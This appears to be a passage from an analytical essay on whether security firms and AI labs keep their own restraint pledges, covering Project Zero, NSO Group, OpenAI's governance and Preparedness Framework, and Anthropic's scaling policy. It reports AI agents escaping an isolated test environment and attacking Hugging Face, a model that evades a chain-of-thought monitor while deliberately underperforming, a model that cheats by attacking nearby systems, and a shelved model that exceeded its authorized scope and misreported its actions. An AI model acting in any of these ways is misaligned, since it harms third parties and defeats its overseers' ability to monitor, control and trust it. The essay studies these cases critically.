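The security company FireEye handled a theft very differently. On 8 December 2020 its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, announced that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen the tools its red team used to test customers' defenses. The same day, although it had not yet seen anyone use the stolen tools, FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly patterns that let other companies' security software recognize them. Its shares fell about 13% the next day. While investigating its own break-in, FireEye also found that the hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software supplier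 to thousands of companies and government agencies, and disclosed this within the week.

FireEye had an easier decision than the NSA about what to disclose. None of its stolen tools used a zero-day, so customers who had installed the available fixes were already safe from much of what the tools could do, and publishing the countermeasures didn't expose a secret source of intelligence. As a listed company, FireEye would probably have had to tell investors something anyway. The decision was also easier partly because FireEye had chosen to keep zero-days out of its toolkit. A red team can learn a lot about a customer's defenses using flaws that are already public, and this earlier choice limited the damage from the theft.

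Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris, develops zero-day exploits for the US government and its closest allies. The main assurance it can offer the public is that it sells only to these customers. Its general manager, Peter Williams, bypassed that restriction by stealing at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and selling them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government among its customers. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency and paid him about $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

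Trenchant had noticed a leak while Williams was still in charge. TechCrunch reported that the company suspected one of its developers and fired him, and that the developer said he was a scapegoat. Prosecutors later said that Williams had stood by while a colleague took the blame for his conduct. An internal investigation is of little use when the person overseeing it may be responsible for the leak.

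As with the anthrax letters, rules about which projects and customers to approve could not have stopped a trusted insider. Exploits are much easier to carry than germs, though, and a thief can sell copies while the owner still has the originals. Until a zero-day is fixed, an agency or company that keeps it relies on everyone with access not to do what Williams did.

### NSO Group's human rights policy

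NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus that can read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals, and the Israeli defense ministry must license its exports. In September 2019, NSO adopted a human rights policy based on United Nations principles. Under the policy, staff assess each prospective customer, and an internal governance, risk and compliance committee can turn down a sale.

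In its first transparency report, published in June 2021, NSO wrote that its reviews had led it to reject more than $300 million in sales opportunities. In the year to April 2021, it had turned down about 15% of potential new Pegasus business on human rights grounds. Since 2016, it had also cut off five customers for misuse, at a cost of more than $100 million. It had 60 customers in 40 countries at the time.

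If those figures are right, NSO showed restraint in the full sense, since it gave up money. But it named neither the customers it refused nor those it cut off, so nobody outside the company could check the figures. The $300 million is also a generous estimate of what NSO gave up, because it counts sales that might never have happened.

The conduct of approved customers is a more serious problem. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had been finding Pegasus on the phones of dissidents and journalists since 2016. NSO adopted its policy in 2019, so later cases are a fairer test of it. In January 2022 the Citizen Lab and the rights group Access Now reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador between July 2020 and November 2021. For much of that time, NSO's committee was refusing the 15% of new business that the company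 later cited.

The Pegasus Project, an investigation by 17 news organizations and Amnesty International, began publishing in July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO's report. The journalists had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as being of interest. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found signs of a successful or attempted Pegasus infection on 37.

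NSO called the investigation's claims false and said the list had nothing to do with Pegasus targets. Its objection to the list is reasonable, because the list's origin is still unclear and a number's presence on it doesn't prove that anyone attacked the phone. The forensic results are much harder to dismiss, because the Citizen Lab independently reviewed Amnesty's methods and found them sound. But Amnesty selected phones that were already on the list, so its results can't show what share of all Pegasus targets were journalists or activists.

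NSO usually responds to individual cases by saying that it doesn't operate Pegasus, can't see whom its customers target, and investigates credible reports of misuse. If NSO can't see the targets, its investigations have to start with an outside complaint, often from the same researchers whose findings it disputes. The review committee could judge a government's record before the sale, but afterwards it depended on the Citizen Lab and others to learn whether it had judged correctly.

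WhatsApp's lawsuit produced evidence that NSO had not chosen to release. WhatsApp sued in October 2019, accusing NSO of using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 phones. American courts rejected NSO's argument that it was entitled to the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. Court documents made public in November 2024 indicated that customers needed to do little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system handled the break-in. They also showed that NSO had kept developing ways to attack through WhatsApp after the lawsuit began. In the same documents, NSO acknowledged cutting off ten customers for abuse, twice the number in its 2021 report.

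In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract, and criticized it for failing to hand over Pegasus's code as ordered. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. That October the judge cut the award to roughly $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO, which had warned that such a ban could put it out of business, appealed. The company says authorized agencies use its technology responsibly to prevent crime and terrorism. The court did not have to decide whether they do, because breaking into WhatsApp's systems was unlawful regardless of the targets.

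American investors bought NSO in 2025. In January 2026, while trying to get off a US trade blacklist, the company published a transparency report that promised greater accountability but omitted how many customers it had rejected, investigated or cut off. NSO had published these figures before, and although they were difficult to check, critics could compare them with the court record. The company could stop publishing them because nobody outside it had the power to require them.

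### Project Zero's deadline

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for zero-days in widely used software, including its own. When the team finds one, it privately tells the maker, which then has 90 days to fix the flaw. A maker that has nearly finished can ask for a short extension. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the technical details, which attackers can read too. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that customers can install the fix. Anderson explained in *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the earlier version of the rule had risked helping opportunistic attackers.

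Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has announced the affected product and the disclosure deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding technical details (SecurityWeek, *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy*). Its *Reporting Transparency* list, updated on 3 November 2026, includes several flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with deadlines of 28 January 2027, so anyone can check on that day whether the team met them.

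Google competes with many of the companies on Project Zero's list and could gain by embarrassing them. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), but also noted that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. That share is reassuring, because a biased team would hide Google's flaws or give Google more time to fix them. The published dates make any extra time easy to spot. In 2022 the team also publicly criticized Google's Pixel and other brands' phones for still lacking fixes that a chip designer had released months earlier.

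A fixed rule like this is easier to trust than case-by-case judgment because outsiders can check it without knowing anyone's motives. They can tell whether Project Zero gave Google an extra month by comparing dates. To judge whether the government's board decided properly about EternalBlue, they would need the secret intelligence the exploit produced, an estimate of the damage it could do, and some idea of what the board's members cared about. The rule also protects the team from pressure, because a Google executive who wants more time for a Google product has to ask for a visible exception, and every rival would then demand the same.

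The rule applies even when waiting would be safer. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that customers might suffer for the sake of a "gotcha". Google added a 14-day grace period the next month. In February 2017, when Microsoft canceled that month's fixes, the team published details of another unfixed Windows flaw because its 90 days had run out.

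Publishing everything can also hurt people the team might want to help. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Google's security teams, including Project Zero, had exposed a sophisticated hacking campaign that was in fact a Western government's counterterrorism operation. Once the makers fixed the flaws, the operation could no longer use them. Some Google employees thought such operations should be off limits. Others replied that the flaws endangered everyone and that Google should not choose which governments could use them. An exception for friendly governments would have required the team to make the same judgments as the government's board, with less information and no public mandate.

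Willis (2025), who leads Project Zero, conceded that the early announcements would bring unwelcome attention to some makers that didn't need them, but thought that a "fair, simple, consistent and transparent policy" was worth it. The team has still made exceptions, such as giving Intel and other companies 216 days to deal with Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in the processors of most computers, including Google's own servers. The longer wait was sensible because the fixes were unusually difficult, but it shows that Google can depart from the rule as long as it is willing to explain why. Google can also rewrite the rule, and outsiders can't see which products the team has chosen not to examine.

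An intelligence agency that adopted a 90-day rule would give up most of its reason for looking for flaws. Schneier has proposed a looser limit. Agencies could keep a flaw for six months, with one six-month extension in exceptional cases, and would then have to report it. Under this limit, they would need a steady supply of new flaws, which may now be easier to get because AI models are finding so many. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) calls for changes to the government's process in response to that increase.

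Schneier's limit would have required the NSA to tell Microsoft about EternalBlue within a year of finding it, and the agency would have lost at least four years of intelligence from the exploit. Nobody outside the agency can say whether that intelligence was worth the damage from WannaCry. But an inspector could check whether the agency had obeyed the limit by using a list of flaws and the dates it found them, whereas checking the board's present decisions would mean reconsidering whether to disclose each flaw.

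## OpenAI: who decides, and what happened to dissenters

In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with another AI project if that project met certain conditions. OpenAI wrote this rule before it had to apply it, as Google did with Project Zero's 90-day deadline. But anyone can check whether Google's deadline has passed, while only OpenAI can say whether it thinks a rival has met the conditions.

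### The founding argument and the promise to step aside

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, and just as hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Nobody could predict when such AI would arrive, so the founders wanted a leading institution that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They were arguing that a rival would do worse, and their main evidence that OpenAI would do better was its nonprofit status. That evidence became much weaker in 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took money from Microsoft.

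The OpenAI Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". To address the worry that its entry would speed up the race, OpenAI said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

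Keeping this promise would be a major act of restraint, because OpenAI would lose its business. But the condition for stopping is loose. OpenAI would have to agree that the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to succeeding, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

OpenAI has never announced that a project met the conditions. It came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, when Reuters reported that its board had approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about replacing Sam Altman as chief executive and possibly combining the two companies. Amodei declined. The directors were trying to resolve a crisis, and Reuters did not report that they were acting on the Charter.

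By 2026 the promise's conditions had at least arguably been met. Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's later restructuring as a loss for the public. If OpenAI was that close, a competitor with comparable models, most obviously Anthropic, could well have had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that the promise covers only a project that gets close "before we do", and that it is ahead, or it could deny that Anthropic is careful enough to qualify. Both replies are defensible, but under the first, the promise never binds OpenAI while it believes it is ahead. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the obligation.

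In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that did not mention the Charter's promise to step aside. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That overstates the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September and OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require the company to publish it. In the new statement, Altman expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. This fits a joint slowdown better than the old promise did, but it does not specify what would trigger the collaboration.

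Critics have also noticed that the word "safely" is missing from some of OpenAI's statements. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of the 2015 press release in which OpenAI wanted AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word also disappeared from the mission statement when OpenAI restructured. These omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI came to care less about safety, because it had already stated the mission without that word in its 2018 Charter and promised "safe and beneficial AGI" in the next sentence.

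### The board that removed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which then controlled the whole company, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for his return. Four days after the firing, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

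The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay and work for his replacement. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, so they had a financial reason to want the old management back. A board in that position can win every vote and still fail to make its decision last, because the company's value is in people who can easily leave for a competitor.

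OpenAI then commissioned a law firm to review the affair. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The finding counts against the popular story that cautious directors were trying to stop a dangerous model. Still, trust and safety are hard to separate here. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said in a May 2024 interview that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by pointing to the review. If Toner was right, the directors may have been unable to oversee safety even if no particular model worried them, because they depended on Altman for information.

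### What the 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which lets it appoint and remove directors however small its stake becomes.

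California's attorney general set out conditions in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware's set out similar ones in a separate statement. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards.

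| Who | Members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's own safety leaders | Recommends approval, more testing or stronger safeguards |
| Chief executive or a stand-in | Sam Altman or a person designated to act for him | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Part-time foundation directors | Can require changes or halt the release |
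| Foundation board | Mostly people who also sit on the company's board | Can replace the company's directors |

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information. He recalled no pushback. Nobody has said publicly which models were delayed or for how long.

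The committee's narrower power to delay a release is probably more useful than the power the board tried to use in 2023, which was to fire the chief executive. Few engineers would quit because a model shipped three weeks late, so the committee can say no without risking the company. It also doesn't have to find a new chief executive at short notice.

The committee has other weaknesses. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and part-time directors without staff mostly see what managers show them. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. That month the foundation added a second, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former OpenAI employee who has only an observer's seat at the company. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

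The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a decision that badly hurt the company would also shrink the foundation's endowment. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, thought the 2025 terms were stronger than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A skeptic quoted in Fortune (2026) expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a share sale.

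All these powers work best just before a release, but OpenAI's worst known safety failure happened earlier, during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI realized a week afterwards that its own models were responsible.

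Every decision that could have prevented this was operational, and none involved a release. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. As of September it was not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

### GPT-6 Astra goes through the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This is a stop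 condition in the full sense, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger it.

The process starts with tests. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. On 6 August 2026, after several days of results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. Experts then tested the model on a hardened web browser, and it built a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and exploited two others that nobody had reported.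 By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. According to Stokel-Walker, the final decision belongs to Altman or someone designated in his place. The Safety and Security Committee can still step in. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after saying that the model might be Critical. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names the person who decided or reports what the advisory group recommended.

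Whether OpenAI obeyed its stop condition depends on what "specified" means. The 2025 framework did not say what Critical safeguards would look like. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, had pointed out the omission. OpenAI had planned to describe the safeguards before any model reached the Critical level. Instead it listed new controls, such as isolated testing and stronger encryption, on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these measures "at the moment of need".

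OpenAI can fairly answer that it specified safeguards and paused the work that fell short of them, which is all its text requires. But that means the stop condition was very weak from the start, because a company can satisfy it by writing a standard the same week it needs one, when the people writing it already know which standard their finished model can pass.

OpenAI did slow down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It admitted to "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Much of this restraint followed the attack on Hugging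 Face, after which almost any company would have tightened its security.

The test results gave OpenAI reasons for both confidence and doubt. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems, Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

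Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was deliberate. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra hid its reasoning only when told to, so the result shows its ability to do so, not its inclination. Britain's AI Security Institute did not have time to finish its own monitoring tests on longer tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability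 across settings".

Reasonable people could have decided either way on the release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavorable results along with the good ones, but it published them on the day of release, too late for anyone outside the company to use them to argue for waiting.

No regulator enforces the stop condition either. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules, and it can face penalties in California for violating that framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found that the newer one leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level. The newer framework also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it applies mostly to models that customers use, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

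### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help.

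Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The comparison with its predecessor seems to have mattered most. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and the other of reporting honestly what it had done.

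OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, so it did not invent the reason it gave in September. But it had not published a score that a model must reach. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 fell short of OpenAI's standard but not what the standard is, so they couldn't tell if OpenAI lowered it next time.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it but may not have made it. Under the framework, it would have been up to Altman or his stand-in, perhaps on the advisory group's recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee could have forced it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit for it, but argued that no private company should be the one to decide.

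OpenAI did not say how much shelving the model cost. It lost a product it had planned to sell within weeks, in a market where rivals release new models every month or two. But its customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The loss was roughly a month's delay if the company could reuse most of its work on the shelved model, but much larger if it had to repeat expensive training.

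OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Businesses that give an AI agent access to their email and accounts do not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved GPT-6.1. Withholding a model that customers would have bought would be better evidence of restraint. Still, Astra's predecessor had gone on sale with a worse record than Astra on several of these tests, so OpenAI had evidently become less tolerant of such behavior.

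### The departures of 2024

OpenAI's treatment of critics first drew wide attention in the spring of 2024. In April it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He later said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. He also said he had earlier irritated managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that it had fired him for raising concerns.

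In May Ilya Sutskever, a founder who had voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind, left the company. So did Jan Leike, who had co-led a team with him that worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

That same week Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, refused, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back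 anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

Altman may well have been right that the company never carried out the threat, but the threat could still silence people, since nobody wants to be the first to test it. Until May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was therefore very poor evidence that they were content with how the company handled risk. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to give up such agreements and to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

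### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, three days after the news about GPT-6.1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told reporters that the three had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) added that some of the material had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organization.

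The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Chan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

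OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", that the three had breached trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't say what the three had shared.

OpenAI's account is plausible. It had just built a model that could break into well-defended systems, and failing to enforce strict rules about what information leaves the company would be reckless. Employers also seldom publish the evidence against people they dismiss, partly for legal reasons. And OpenAI does tolerate some very public worry, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, kept his job after voicing it. Three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported.

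The researchers' account is plausible too. A company's rules on speaking to outside evaluators are likely to be vague, and managers who dislike an evaluator's findings can enforce vague rules selectively. METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack about a month earlier. Pachocki's essay is also a limited comparison, since he warned about the whole industry and did not disclose information that could embarrass OpenAI in particular.

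Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company that resents the work can punish a real violation more harshly. Judging this would require seeing the messages and the rule, and knowing how the company treated other employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons. The resemblance to Aschenbrenner's case is a reason to ask for that evidence, but it doesn't prove a pattern, because one would expect a company to fire people for leaks anyway.

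The researchers' warning about the effect on their former colleagues is stronger than their case about motive, because it doesn't depend on who is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". Cautious employees will talk to evaluators less if they don't know which conversation got someone fired. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three researchers, by publishing what staff may tell an approved evaluator. This became more pressing in November, when the company agreed to let several outside assessors work inside it.

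The letter was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee oversees OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices", which could easily include how its safety staff deal with outside investigators. But OpenAI has never published how it interprets that phrase, so the three could not know whether they were appealing to a body that could review their dismissal.

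## Anthropic: its pause pledge, its trust and its critics

Years before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, another group of its employees had left over similar worries. Seven of them founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders were too casual about safety and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. The founders' new company joined the race that worried them, so they needed a reason to think it would make the race safer.

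### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled that people used to talk about AI as if it carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the chance depended on how developers worked, so a company that made careful choices could lower it. He also expected those choices to spread. Other companies could copy the safety techniques that Anthropic published, good practices would attract talented people whom rivals also wanted, and published risk analyses would help the public oversee the industry. He calls this the *race to the top*. His test is whether overall risk is lower than "what it would be if we didn't exist", which is the right comparison for any organization that joins a race it considers dangerous.

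Amodei's most specific evidence concerns hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is recalling events that support his own strategy, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the method but worried that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite the practice whether or not it influenced them.

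Rivals' actions are better evidence. Within months of Anthropic publishing its safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) noted. But publishing a framework is easy compared with letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic promised to do that in September 2026, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite outsiders in, because its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face.

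Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still pull others upward, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for leading. If Anthropic could have had much of the same influence from second place, leading is worthwhile only if the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals toward better safety practices but also into a race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

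### What early supporters expected

For its first few years, Anthropic seemed to deal with this tension by staying slightly behind the frontier. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both later said that conversations with Amodei gave them the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward with its releases.

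In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than OpenAI's best model on most common tests. Some supporters felt misled. Others replied that Anthropic had never promised to stay behind its competitors. The 2023 statement supports this reply, since it expresses a wish and describes a past decision but contains no commitment about future releases.

Both sides may be remembering honestly. An impression from a private conversation is about the weakest kind of commitment, because nobody can check what the speaker promised or whether he broke it. But Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from the AI safety community, where many people would have cared a lot about this point. If some of them joined or invested because of a promise the company had not made, its leaders gained from the misunderstanding and had a duty to correct it.

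Amodei now writes that "our theory of change remains the same today". Anthropic does still hope that rivals will copy good practices, but its attitude to speed has changed. In 2023 it did not want to accelerate AI, and by October 2026 it was telling investors that its success depended on building the best frontier models.

### The pledge to pause and its replacement

Anthropic made its written promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

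For a while the policy worked much as a safety rule should. To meet its standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It also checked its own compliance, and Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in 2024, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These lapses were small, and a company that didn't care about the policy probably wouldn't have looked for them.

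But Anthropic also revised the policy several times, and nearly all the changes made it easier to follow, though each had a reasonable explanation. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between tests to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines produced rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated the new safeguards, it decided that the security standard didn't have to cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model.

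On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic gave three reasons:

1. Its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Such findings did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
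2. The political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and the US government had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped.
3. One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These reasons are probably all true, but they don't all justify weakening the pledge. Ambiguous results are a reason for caution, and Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. A company's own restraint matters more when governments don't act, because nobody else will restrain it. The point about impossible safeguards is the most serious, but a pledge to pause is meant for when a company cannot build adequate safeguards, so Anthropic was giving up the promise partly because it might have to keep it.

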